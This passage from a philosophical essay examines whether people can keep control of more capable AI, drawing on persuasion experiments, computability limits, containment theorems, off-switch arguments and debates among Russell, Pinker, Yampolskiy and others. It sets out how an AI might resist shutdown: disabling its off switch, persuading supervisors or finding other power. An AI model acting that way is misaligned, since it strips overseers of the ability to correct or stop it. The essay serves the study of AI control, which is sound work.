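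People can sometimes defeat an armed takeover by refusing to cooperate. In March 1920 Wolfgang Kapp, a German nationalist, seized the government in Berlin with the help of rebel troops. Workers went on a general strike, many senior officials refused to carry out his orders, and he gave up within a week.

Collective refusal could also work against machines, as long as the machines need people. Today's AI systems depend on people who make chips, run power stations and repair data centres, and those people could stop. Butler's humans could have refused to tend their machines, but they were too comfortable. Refusing can also be expensive. The parcel company that would go bankrupt within a week of turning off its system has a strong reason to wait for its competitors to turn theirs off first.

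La Boétie's argument depends on the tyrant needing his subjects' eyes and hands. An ultra-intelligent machine might have its own cameras and robots, and people whose work it didn't need would have nothing to withdraw. They might refuse as bravely as the Berlin strikers did and still achieve nothing. Refusal works because the ruler depends on the people who refuse. A machine can depend on a power cable in the same way, and a broken cable can stop it as effectively as a strike can. Spirit matters because it helps people act together even when they suffer for it, but it can't make the machine need them.

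A defender might reply that people who never submit inwardly are not really dominated, even in chains. Under that definition, though, a machine could run the whole world against everybody's wishes without dominating anyone, and the claim would no longer be about control.

### Influence that goes unnoticed

People can refuse only if they notice there is something to refuse. Epictetus held that nobody can force a person to accept what is false, and that people who accept something false do so because it seems true to them. A machine that could change what seems true to people could therefore get their sincere consent without having to overcome their will.

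There is now good evidence on how far AI can influence people's choices, though it does not show whether people have a soul or free will. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The researchers, several of them at the British government's AI Security Institute, registered their plans in advance. In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation, typically about 14 minutes long, with a randomly assigned persuader and rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

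| Persuader | Number | Average shift compared with control (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| Returning debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
| AI | 6 models | about 13 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Coaching let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but their results didn't improve by a statistically significant amount. Among people who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human persuader.

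In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

The AI seems to have won mainly by supplying more information. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and across the different kinds of persuader, the total number of claims predicted the shift in opinion better than the number of accurate claims did. But this can't be the whole explanation, because an AI that had to write short, slow messages still made about 12 claims, apparently more than twice as many as the coached debaters, and was no more persuasive than they were.

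Two findings bear on whether people can be influenced without noticing. When more of their partner's claims were false, people were almost no more likely to feel that the partner had made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were also about equally associated with persuasion. The researchers didn't tell people whether their partner was human, so the experiments can't show whether knowing would have protected them. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

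The effects mostly faded. The researchers contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, in a follow-up they hadn't registered in advance. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The researchers could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect, and they detected no effect on new donations. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers in writing, with little at stake. Friends, doctors or experienced negotiators might be more persuasive than the study's human persuaders, and nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would make the effects last.

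A defender of inner freedom can accept all these numbers, because participants could leave after the second exchange and about half of the initial opponents did not end up as supporters. Epictetus could say that nobody forced the others. But a shift in average opinion can decide a close election, or a committee's vote on whether to switch a system off, even if many individuals don't change their minds. The study didn't test such decisions, and an engineer who knows that a system may be dangerous would presumably be harder to persuade than a volunteer deciding whether to give away a pound.

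The AI did lose its lead over the coached debaters when it had to write at human speed and length, but the researchers imposed that limit, not the people it was talking to.

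## Do limits on prediction and computation decide who controls whom?

Some limits apply to every machine, however intelligent, whether or not anybody imposes them. No machine can measure the wind exactly, and there are problems that no program can solve. Such limits help people keep control only if they restrict the machine more than they restrict people. A machine that can't predict people might not be able to dominate them, but the same limits apply to people trying to predict the machine.

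### Minds too complex to model

Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith believe there is a limit of this kind. Landgrebe and Smith (2025), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, argue that artificial general intelligence (AI that equals or exceeds human intelligence) is impossible for mathematical reasons. The book is the second edition of one that came out in 2022, and its main argument hasn't changed. It runs roughly as follows:

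1. A computer can only run algorithms, and every algorithm carries out some mathematical model.
2. To give a computer general intelligence, engineers would need an adequate model of whatever produces human intelligence.
3. Human intelligence comes from a complex system, namely the human organism in its natural and social surroundings.
4. Nobody can construct an adequate mathematical model of a complex system.
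5. So no computer will ever have general intelligence.

If this is right, nobody will ever build Good's ultra-intelligent machine, and the argument for an intelligence explosion fails at its first premise. Landgrebe and Smith are strict materialists, so unlike the Vatican, they don't appeal to a soul. They think the mind is physical but that mathematics can't capture it.

Landgrebe and Smith use "complex" in a technical sense. In a complex system, energy flows in from outside, the parts change how they affect one another, and the range of possible states doesn't stay fixed. Even the simplest living things are complex in this sense, but a clock is not, because a few equations describe everything it does. The philosopher Ragnar Fjelland (2024), in *Computers will not acquire general intelligence*, cites two of their examples. One is a single-celled archaeum, in which more than 100,000 biomolecules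 interact. The other is a pause in a conversation. How long it should last depends on whether the speakers are at a funeral or a cocktail party, what they think of each other, and whether one of them has just looked at his phone. Computers can still model parts of such systems. Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why machines do not understand*, compare the best possible computer model of a mind to a weather forecast, which captures some of the weather but not all.

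*Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) bases the fourth premise on ergodicity. A process is ergodic if the average over one long history equals the average over all possible histories. The paper illustrates a non-ergodic process with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters, in which each coin toss multiplies a gambler's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6. The two multipliers average 1.05, so average wealth grows by 5% a toss. But one good toss and one bad toss together multiply a gambler's wealth by 0.9. If gamblers start with £100 each, the typical gambler has about 52 pence after 100 tosses, while a few extremely lucky ones raise the average to about £13,150.

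A machine learning system that made few errors on past data will make few errors in future only if the new data come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life keeps producing situations from a different distribution, so good performance in training does not guarantee good performance later.

### Does coping with novelty require a model?

The gamble is non-ergodic, but anyone with a pocket calculator can work out how it will tend to go, so non-ergodicity alone can't be what prevents prediction. Landgrebe and Smith admit that the example doesn't carry over to real complex systems. Their argument therefore has to rest on the claim that real life produces new kinds of events that no model has allowed for.

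The second premise is weaker because Good defined an ultra-intelligent machine by its performance, so it wouldn't have to reproduce the system that gives people their intelligence. Chess programs beat grandmasters without modelling a grandmaster's brain. William Rapaport, a computer scientist at Buffalo, makes a related objection in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024). He argues that Landgrebe and Smith have shown only that a perfect model is practically impossible with current mathematics, and that perfection may be unnecessary or even unhelpful.

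Landgrebe and Smith's account of the brain also causes trouble for their argument. They say that the brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and that this ability is intelligence. But the brain is a physical system that evolution produced without a mathematical model of anything, so a physical system can cope with new situations that nobody modelled beforehand. They can reply that a brain isn't a computer, and that a computer can only run a model. That may be so, but the model only has to produce good enough responses, and it can do that without describing the brain or everything that might happen in the world. Whether trained models can respond well enough is largely an empirical question.

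Some defenders of machine intelligence appeal to the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, according to which a universal quantum computer could perfectly simulate any finite physical system, including a brain. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the principle is a conjecture, and that using it would require the equations and starting state of roughly 10^26 interacting particles. This is a good objection to copying a brain particle by particle, but it has little bearing on systems that learn from text, because nobody builds those by simulating a brain.

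### What recent systems do to the argument

Landgrebe and Smith predict that machines will fail new tests that developers can't prepare for, because the machines can't cope with "token sequences that are absent from their training material". (A token is a word or part of a word.) They argue that high scores on existing tests mean little, because the questions have often leaked into the training data.

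The main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems on which the best systems scored near 80%. In February 2026 OpenAI announced it would stop reporting results on it. Its staff had found that several companies' models could reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory. They had also audited 138 problems that a strong model kept failing and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. When a newer test that used private code came out, leading models scored only about 23% on it, though its problems were also longer and harder.

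The leaked solutions support Landgrebe and Smith, but the flawed problems partly support the other side, because some of the faulty tests rejected correct solutions, which makes a model look worse than it is.

The mathematical results of 2026 are harder for Landgrebe and Smith to explain. If the Lean-checked proofs among OpenAI's manuscripts settle open problems, those proofs can't have been in the training material. Their prediction about unfamiliar token sequences made no exception for mathematics, though Landgrebe and Smith could reply that it is the kind of closed, orderly field where computers should do well.

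Conversation is a fairer test, since Landgrebe and Smith have long argued that machines can't keep up with people's shifting intentions in a dialogue. AI did better than elite debaters in persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. But those were short typed conversations, so they don't show that a machine could manage a long friendship or a hostage negotiation, or that the AI understood anything. Landgrebe and Smith say in *Intelligence. And what computers still can't do* that language models don't know anything and merely compute the most likely output. Even if that is true, an AI could still talk a supervisor out of switching it off.

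Landgrebe and Smith accept that flawed benchmarks don't prove their thesis. The audits weaken one argument for general intelligence but don't show that it is impossible.

Even if Landgrebe and Smith are right that no machine will ever have general intelligence, people might still lose control. Fjelland accepts their argument but rejects the book's title, because he thinks what technology does to people matters as much as what it can do. People who stop practising a skill may lose it, and then they depend on the machine that took it over. Landgrebe and Smith expect narrow AI to transform people's lives. Narrow systems that each beat people at one thing, such as trading, hacking or aiming weapons, could together be very difficult to control even if none of them were generally intelligent.

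An anonymous reviewer argued in Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023) that complexity might rule out a guarantee that AI is safe, rather than AI itself, because people often build things they don't understand. I think this is the most important criticism of the book as an argument about control. If complex systems are hard to model, that is a bigger problem for a supervisor who wants a guarantee, and so needs to know what a machine will do, than for a builder, who only needs it to work.

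### Doing the opposite of what the predictor expects

In the 1950s and 1960s several writers argued that people could escape prediction even if everything they did had a cause. Karl Popper argued in 1950 that a calculating machine could never fully predict its own future. In 1960 the physicist and brain researcher Donald MacKay imagined a scientist who predicts a woman's next choice by examining her brain. If he tells her the prediction and she believes him, her brain is no longer in the state he based it on, so the prediction may no longer be correct.

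In 1965, the philosopher Michael Scriven imagined that the woman was determined to prove the predictor wrong. If he tells her she will take the left road, she takes the right one. If he keeps his prediction secret but she has the same information and computing power as he does, she can work out the prediction and do the opposite. Scriven concluded that some human choices are unpredictable in principle.

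David Lewis and Jane Richardson found the flaw in Scriven's argument a year later. Let P be the number of steps the predictor has to compute, and A the number for the avoider. If the predictor can predict the avoider only by following her reasoning to the end, P must be larger than A. But her reasoning includes a complete copy of his, so A must be larger than P. Either of them might have enough time to finish, but they can't both have enough, as Scriven's argument requires.

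Good took up the subject in a 1971 note on free will and the speed of computation, and speed does matter here. Suppose the woman has one minute to choose, in which she can compute a million steps and a machine can compute a trillion. The machine can follow everything she will think and still have nearly the whole minute left. If it keeps its prediction secret, she can't escape the prediction by outthinking the machine. Scriven's argument therefore protects whichever side computes more, which would presumably be an ultra-intelligent machine.

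A slower thinker can avoid being predicted by choosing at random. If she chooses between two roads by flipping a fair coin that nobody can predict, no computer can guess her choice more than half the time on average. This protects her in games such as rock-paper-scissors, where a player who chooses each move with equal probability can't do worse than break even on average. It doesn't help much in chess, where a player who moves at random loses even though her opponent can't predict her moves.

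Speed doesn't help a predictor who has to announce his prediction, since she can always make it false. But a person who always does the opposite of what she hears is very easy to steer. A machine that wanted her to go right would only have to tell her that she was going to go left. (Parents of small children sometimes use this method.)

Announced predictions can also come true when people's reactions vary more gradually with the forecast. Herbert Simon showed this for elections in 1954. Suppose some voters desert whichever candidate the forecast favours, so that a forecast share of p produces an actual share of 0.7 − 0.4p. A forecast of 60% then produces 46%, but a forecast of 50% comes true. A forecaster who knows how people will react can often find a forecast that will come true, or choose one that produces the result he wants.

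### Chaos

Chaos limits prediction even when nobody is trying to avoid it. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors grow until they swamp the forecast. Suppose that the largest possible error is 1, that a forecaster measures the starting state to within 10^-10, and that the error doubles at each step. After n steps it is

10^-10 × 2^n

After 33 steps the error is about 0.86, and the forecast is useless. An instrument a thousand times more precise extends the forecast by only about ten steps, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024.

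| Error at the start | Steps until the error is about 1 |
|---|---|
| 10^-4 | 13 |
| 10^-7 | 23 |
| 10^-10 | 33 |
| 10^-13 | 43 |

More intelligence can't extend predictions much when measurement errors double at each step. A machine that measured a billion times more accurately than people would see only about 30 steps further ahead. We should therefore expect an ultra-intelligent machine to fail if it tried to plan the next century in detail.

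But a machine competing with people only has to predict further ahead than they do. In June 1944 the Allies' forecasters predicted a short break in the bad weather over the English Channel. The German forecasters, who had far fewer reports from the Atlantic, did not expect an invasion in such conditions. Neither side could have forecast the weather for July, but a day or two of extra foresight was enough for the Allies to surprise the German army.

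### Steering without foresight

Controlling something usually takes much less than being able to predict it. Nobody can predict which way a broom balanced upright on a hand will fall, but most people can learn to keep it up by watching it and moving the hand.

A controller can do the same with the doubling error. Suppose it measures the error at every step, using an instrument accurate only to 0.001, and removes whatever it measures. An error of at most 0.001 remains, which doubles to at most 0.002 before the next correction. The controller can therefore keep the error within 0.002 indefinitely, with an instrument ten million times less accurate than the one that allowed forecasts of only 33 steps.

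A controller has to act quickly. If it corrects the system only every ten steps, the error grows about a thousandfold between corrections and reaches about 1. It also needs enough power to move the system. People can balance a broom, but they don't have the power to steer a hurricane. So chaos doesn't protect people from a machine that watches them closely and reacts quickly. Chaos also doesn't stop people from controlling a machine they can't predict, unless they react too slowly, as Wiener worried they would.

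The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby worked out another requirement in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). Under his law of requisite variety, a regulator needs enough different responses to match the disturbances it faces. Suppose there are 100 possible disturbances and 20 possible responses, and any single response leads to a different outcome for each disturbance. Then even the best regulator can't reduce the number of different outcomes below 100 / 20 = 5. To guarantee a single outcome, it needs 100 responses.

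The law only requires the regulator to choose the right response when a disturbance arrives, so the regulator doesn't have to predict which one will come next. A person with a fire extinguisher, a bucket and a first-aid kit can deal with several kinds of accident without foreseeing any of them.

A machine might be able to govern people without having a separate response for each of the enormous number of ways they behave. The calculation assumes that each disturbance needs its own response, but often one response handles many. A locked door, for example, stops nearly everyone who wants to get in, whatever their reasons. Biologists also have no difficulty keeping a small roundworm in a dish, even though, according to Astral Codex Ten, they still can't model its behaviour after mapping the connections between all 302 of its neurons.

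People can use the same shortcut on machines by cutting the power, which stops many faults at once, including ones nobody has thought of. This fails if the machine has found another source of power or persuaded someone not to cut the power, and an ultra-intelligent machine would be better than people at finding such ways around a shutdown. If it were trying to escape, requisite variety would probably be harder for its supervisors to achieve than for the machine.

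### Can a program check every program?

Supervisors would not have to react as quickly if they could tell in advance whether a machine was dangerous. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca et al., 2021) proves that no program can determine this for every machine. The proof relies on the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program will ever stop.

Suppose a program called Halt always gave the correct answer to this question. A programmer could then write another program, Contrary, which reads the text of a program and runs Halt to check whether that program would stop if it were given its own text. If Halt outputs "stops", Contrary runs forever, and if Halt outputs "runs forever", Contrary stops. When Contrary is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what Halt predicts, as Scriven's avoider does. Either output is wrong, so a program like Halt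 can't exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues extend this from stopping to harm:

1. Suppose a program called Harm could always tell whether a given program, running on a given input, would harm humans.
2. Take any program T and input I, and write a new program that first runs T on I, cut off from the outside world, and then carries out some action that harms humans.
3. The new program harms humans if T stops, and harms nobody if T runs forever.
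4. Harm could therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so Harm can't exist either.

For example, a very short program could check the even numbers one by one, looking for one greater than 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and launch a missile if it finds one. According to Goldbach's conjecture, no such number exists, but nobody has proved the conjecture in nearly three centuries. So nobody can say for certain whether the program is harmless.

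To apply the theorem to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that it could run any program, that its input could be as complex as the state of the world, and that it could do at least one thing that harms humans. They conclude that no single algorithm can solve the problem of containing it. Their wording later became more careful. The abstract of *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) describes containment as impossible in principle, but in the 2021 abstract they say this only of "total containment". In the 2021 paper, they also allow for approximate methods with an arbitrarily small but nonzero error rate.

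### Programs that people can check

The best-known reply is *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge. It points out that the theorem is about arbitrary programs, while people want to know about particular ones. No procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Similarly, anyone can tell what a program will do if it only prints "I am not dangerous" and stops.

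An example from the original paper now supports this reply. A busy beaver is the program that writes the most symbols before stopping, among all simple programs of a given size. No algorithm can identify the busy beaver for every size. When Alfonseca and colleagues wrote, nobody knew whether about 40 programs of size five ever stop. In 2024 an online group of amateurs and researchers settled them all and had a computer check the proof. But they have also found a program of size six for which the answer depends on an unsolved mathematical problem. So people can often answer particular cases of an undecidable question, but not always, even for very small programs.

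They also don't have to decide every case. The theorem rules out a checker that is always right, but not one that rejects every program it can't prove safe. That checker would reject the Goldbach program, which might be safe, but rejecting it would hurt nobody. An engineer could also disconnect the missile and let the program run, without knowing anything about prime numbers. Some programming languages already work like a cautious checker. A commenter in the online discussion *Rice's Theorem says that AIs can't determine much* notes that languages such as Coq accept only programs that are certain to stop.

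It is harder to say whether a cautious checker would approve anything useful. Alfonseca and colleagues think it wouldn't. Formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check software, works for restricted programs such as those that schedule trains, but they argue that a superintelligence dealing with epidemics or poverty would need a general programming language and information about the whole world. CSER replies that even a machine better than people at everything wouldn't have to run arbitrary programs, because the problems people care about aren't arbitrary. Neither side proves its point, and the theorem doesn't show which is right.

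*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) suggests building safe systems from parts already proved safe. In its simplest design, a judge program checks each of the AI's outputs and replaces any it rejects with a harmless one. As long as the AI and the judge always finish running, no rejected output can get out, and nobody has to understand the AI.

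This makes defining the judge the main practical difficulty, as Melo and colleagues admit. A judge for a system that estimates the probability that a picture shows a cat only has to check that the answer is between 0 and 1, but a judge for a system that gives military advice would have to recognise bad advice. Melo and colleagues also warn that an agent, which runs a model repeatedly in a loop, may never stop, so checking each output no longer covers the whole system. They would set a fixed limit on the agent's number of steps.

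Real computers have limited memory, so in theory someone could check every state a computer might be in. Melo and colleagues suggest 2^80 states as a manageable number. A computer that checked a billion billion states a second would finish in about two weeks. But a memory of just one million bits, far less than a phone has, gives 2^1,000,000 states, a number with more than 300,000 digits.

A system that rewrites itself is harder to check than one that stays fixed. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) accepts that people could verify one fixed system at one moment, but argues that no algorithm can determine in general whether a system that is safe now will still be safe after it next changes itself. He argues that a second AI acting as supervisor wouldn't solve this, because a supervisor able to check a general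 AI would itself be a general AI that needed checking.

This would matter in an intelligence explosion, but his result is also about deciding every case. Engineers could let a machine rewrite everything except its filter, or refuse to run any new version without a proof. Gumbau Mezquita says that such measures each sacrifice something, such as generality, speed or an exact guarantee. A machine might lose a little generality and still be far better than people at everything Good had in mind, but nobody knows whether it would have to lose more.

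These theorems also limit what machines can predict. A person with pencil and paper can carry out any program, so no algorithm can predict every person in every situation. An AI that reads another AI's code faces the same limit. People have one advantage, because they can choose to build machines that are easy to check, while machines can't choose how people are built. Developers currently make little use of this advantage, because they choose large neural networks for their performance, whether or not anyone can prove things about them.

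### Yampolskiy's wider claim

Yampolskiy draws on results like these to argue that people can't fully control advanced AI. He deliberately considers the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and grants that a noughts-and-crosses program is completely controllable. He also thinks the burden of proof is on the optimists, since nobody has shown that the control problem can be solved.

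That is a reasonable complaint about research that takes a solution for granted, but the lack of a proof that control is possible doesn't show that it's impossible. Yampolskiy quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who warned that calling safe AI impossible is a claim about every method anyone will ever think of, which a single counterexample would refute. Yampolskiy says he wants to offer rigorous arguments and, where possible, mathematical proofs, but much of his case consists of other people's opinions. He also notes that those who think AI is uncontrollable have offered no rigorous proofs either.

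He also presents a dilemma between control and safety. If people stay in control, they may give contradictory or malicious orders, and if the machine decides everything, people aren't in control. This shows that control isn't enough to make people safe. But the claim of lasting control is only that people can keep control, and the dilemma doesn't disprove that.

Landgrebe and Smith argue that machines will never match the mind because nobody can model it perfectly. Yampolskiy reaches the opposite conclusion, that people will never control a superintelligence, from the similar premise that nobody can verify one perfectly. Rapaport's objection that perfection may not be needed therefore counts against both arguments.

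Yampolskiy can reply, as Landgrebe and Smith cannot, that people might not recover from a single failure. This reply is strong if the risk stays the same from year to year, but weaker if people learn from experience. If the risk of losing control were one in a thousand in the first year and halved every year after that, the total risk over all future years would be less than one in five hundred. The risk would never reach zero, but people would probably keep control forever. Whether the risk would fall depends on engineering and politics, and can't be determined by a theorem about computation.

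The political problem may be harder than the technical one. Yampolskiy quotes an argument that even a proven safe AI wouldn't solve the problem worldwide, because somebody could copy it, remove the safety measures and distribute the result, or build an unsafe one independently. The reply that people need to verify only the systems they build answers this only if everyone who can build a dangerous system verifies it.

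In *On the Logical Impossibility of Solving the Control Problem*, Rudnick (2019) goes further than Yampolskiy and tries to prove that control is logically impossible. He argues that only something at least as intelligent as a superintelligence could limit what it does, and that no human could do so because a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any human. He acknowledges that a fungus can take over the body of a more intelligent ant, but replies that his premise is only about superintelligences. That makes the premise look like a restatement of the conclusion. The premise also has a counterexample, because a power cut has no intelligence but would leave a superintelligence unable to do much.

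If controlling something more intelligent is impossible, the machines have the same problem. Yampolskiy quotes Gans, who points out that an AI about to switch on a more powerful AI would have to worry about losing control of it. An ultra-intelligent machine that couldn't verify its successor might refuse to build one, which would slow or stop an intelligence explosion. It might also find a way to make its successor keep its aims. Control of a more intelligent machine would then be possible, though people might not be able to use the same method. If the machine built a successor without such a method, both it and people could lose control to the successor.

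## Can a less capable party keep control of a more capable one?

A power cut can stop a machine without anyone choosing the moment, but people who want to control a machine have to decide when to stop it, and the machine may be much better than they are at influencing that decision. Many scientists grant that machines could become far more intelligent than people and still expect people to stay in charge. Their reasons concern what machines will want, how slowly societies change or how well engineers can design, so they don't have to claim that a soul or a mathematical theorem sets people above machines.

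### Turning off the power

Alan Turing mentioned the simplest method of control in "Can Digital Computers Think?", a BBC radio talk of 15 May 1951 (Jones, 2004, *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*). He said that a thinking machine might be more intelligent than humans, and asked where that would leave humans. Even if people could keep the machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", they should feel "greatly humbled" as a species. He compared this to the possibility that pigs or rats might overtake humans, which nobody worries about because people have lived with these animals for so long without their becoming much more intelligent.

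Turing said people should feel humbled even if turning off the power worked, but he didn't say that it would. In another talk from about the same time, he said people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*. He pointed out that machines wouldn't die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another.

As Wiener warned, people may not recognise a strategic moment until it is too late.

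In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, Russell writes that "we can always just switch it off" is perhaps the most common response among AI researchers. He replies that a superintelligent machine will already have thought of this and taken steps to prevent it. He thinks saying we can switch it off is like saying we can beat the Go program AlphaGo by putting stones on the right squares.

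The comparison with AlphaGo assumes that the machine can stop people from switching it off. AlphaGo beat the best Go players in the world, but anyone with access to its hardware could have unplugged it, because all it could do was choose moves on the board. A superintelligence that managed factories and talked to thousands of people a day would have many more ways to prevent a shutdown. Russell's reply is therefore strong for a machine that already acts widely in the world, but weaker for one that people have kept to a narrow task.

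### Intelligence without ambition

A more capable machine might have no reason to resist control. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, Steven Pinker argues that people who fear a takeover confuse intelligence with motivation. Intelligence is the ability to find new means to a goal, and the goal has to come from somewhere else. Humans want to dominate rivals and amass resources, he argues, because they evolved by natural selection, a competitive process, but nobody has to give a machine the same desires. Yann LeCun has often made the same argument, and Russell quotes him as saying that AI systems won't have destructive emotions "unless we build these emotions into them".

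Russell answers, much as he did to Searle, that even a machine with no emotions or love of life will try to stay switched on and acquire resources, because both help it achieve its goal. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes his best-known version of the point: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

A machine's reason to disable its off switch is stronger when shutdown is more likely. Suppose a robot values a delivered cup of coffee at 10 and cares about nothing else. If it expects a 5% chance of being switched off on the way, the switch lowers the expected value of the delivery by 0.5, and the robot will disable the switch if doing so loses less than 0.5 through delay or spilled coffee. If the chance is one in a million, disabling the switch gains only 0.00001, and almost any inconvenience outweighs that. Long projects give a machine a much stronger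 reason, because the risk accumulates. A machine that needs a hundred years to finish its work, and faces a 1% chance of permanent shutdown each year, has only a 37% chance of finishing.

Russell is right that almost any goal gives a machine some reason to avoid being switched off, but a machine won't necessarily act on that reason. The reason also depends on the machine pursuing a fixed goal. Russell calls building machines this way the standard model of AI, and he wants engineers to abandon it.

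LeCun's argument also has a gap, because it depends on builders knowing which traits they build into a machine. Much of a trained model's behaviour comes from human text, which contains plenty of jealousy and ambition.

Pinker also considers machines that do harm by accident, such as one that floods a town because somebody told it to keep the water behind a dam at a certain level. He thinks such scenarios are self-refuting because they require people clever enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control of the world without testing it. They also require a machine that can rewire brains but can't work out what its owner meant. He counts interpreting what a speaker means and balancing conflicting goals as part of intelligence.

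Language models have made this argument more convincing, since they usually understand what people mean by a loosely worded request. But if being intelligent is different from wanting something, as Pinker himself says, then a machine can understand exactly what its owner meant without wanting to do it. Russell gives a similar answer to Rodney Brooks, who thinks a program clever enough to subvert human society would have to understand the problems it was causing. Russell says it might well understand them, but they wouldn't matter to it if nobody had included them in its goal.

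Pinker writes that even if a machine wanted power, it would remain "an impotent brain in a vat" without human cooperation, since somebody has to build its processors and robots. That dependence would let people go on strike against the machines. But people cooperate with employers they have never met, and a machine with money could hire them.

Pinker's remedy for a malevolent, always-on, tamperproof computer is "Don't build one". This is sensible advice, but it works only if people follow it, so it amounts to saying that people can keep control if they act well. He expects them to act well because of what he calls the culture of safety. In advanced societies, rates of death in industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95%, and often by 99%, since their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century. Governments and engineers achieved this by studying accident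 statistics and changing rules and designs.

Russell answers that the same culture produced Chernobyl and Fukushima. He adds that a culture of safety consists of people pointing out what might go wrong, so it can't be a reason to stop worrying. Neither reply shows that the improvement Pinker describes won't extend to AI. A more serious problem for Pinker's argument is that engineers learned from thousands of separate accidents, most of which left other people able to correct the fault. Nobody could correct a permanent loss of control, so the culture of safety is good evidence that people will reduce frequent small failures but much weaker evidence that they will prevent this one.

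In the same essay, Pinker gave another reason not to worry, which was that AI systems could handle only well-defined problems that needed no stepwise or abstract reasoning. That was roughly true of most systems in 2019, but it isn't true of models that prove theorems.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a more detailed case for human control in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They call AI "a tool that we can and should remain in control of" and argue that staying in control requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so by "normal" they don't mean unimportant.

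"AI as Normal Technology" argues that the debate should be about power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, rather than intelligence. Humans became powerful by using tools, and the paper treats AI as another tool. It therefore argues that there is no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who have AI to help them. It also questions whether intelligence belongs on a single scale.

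*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique that quotes the essay at length, objects that this makes human superiority true by definition. If the comparison is always between AI and "people plus AI", any improvement in AI also improves the human side. Russell had already answered the point about scales when the writer Kevin Kelly made it. Chimpanzees probably have better short-term memories than humans, so neither species is ahead in everything. But chimpanzees still survive only because humans allow it.

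After losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, Garry Kasparov promoted chess played by teams of a human and a computer, and for years he argued that such teams beat the strongest computers. According to the critique, the human partner became useless around 2013. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a human can now hardly do better than defer to the computer, but they attribute this to speed and think chess is unusual. They believe many other areas are so unpredictable that people already perform about as well as anything could.

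The critique's counterexample is protein structure prediction, where human methods stalled at about 40% accuracy and the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%. The human limit was far below what was possible. This doesn't show that elections or wars are equally predictable. But the chess example matters for control even if it is unusual, because a person who always accepts the computer's move has passively lost control of the game, even though they still move the pieces.

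Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI wouldn't do much better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. In the donation experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI clearly outdid professional canvassers. This is a weak test of the prediction, because giving away a few pence barely harms the donor, but the result doesn't support the idea that trained persuaders are close to the limit of persuasion.

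Their other main argument is that societies adopt new technology slowly. A survey in August 2024 found that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but only for 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. People have to change their habits and organisations have to change their procedures, which took decades with earlier general-purpose technologies. If AI adoption is as slow, people will have time to find and correct faults, which they must do to keep control.

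*AI is Not Normal Technology* grants that adoption may be slow but says this reflects institutions rather than AI. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that within two to ten years AI will begin to improve itself and become capable enough to overcome the limits that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on. That prediction depends on the returns to self-improvement, which nobody knows yet.

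AI adoption can be slow across the economy but very fast in a few places. A hospital may take ten years to change how it keeps records, while an AI company hands a growing share of its research to its own models within months. Humans might lose control at such companies first. Even slow adoption can end in dependence. Electricity took decades to spread, and hardly any city could now do without it for a month. Dependence on AI could weaken human control more than dependence on electricity does, because AI systems make decisions and electricity doesn't.

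In a later guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor describe their subject as the medium-term future of AI. Their essay makes a prediction only about the foreseeable future. Even if they are right about the next twenty years, that would not tell us much about whether humans will *always* keep control.

### Surgeons, mothers and slaves

People often support their expectations about machines with an example of a weaker party that does, or does not, control a stronger one.

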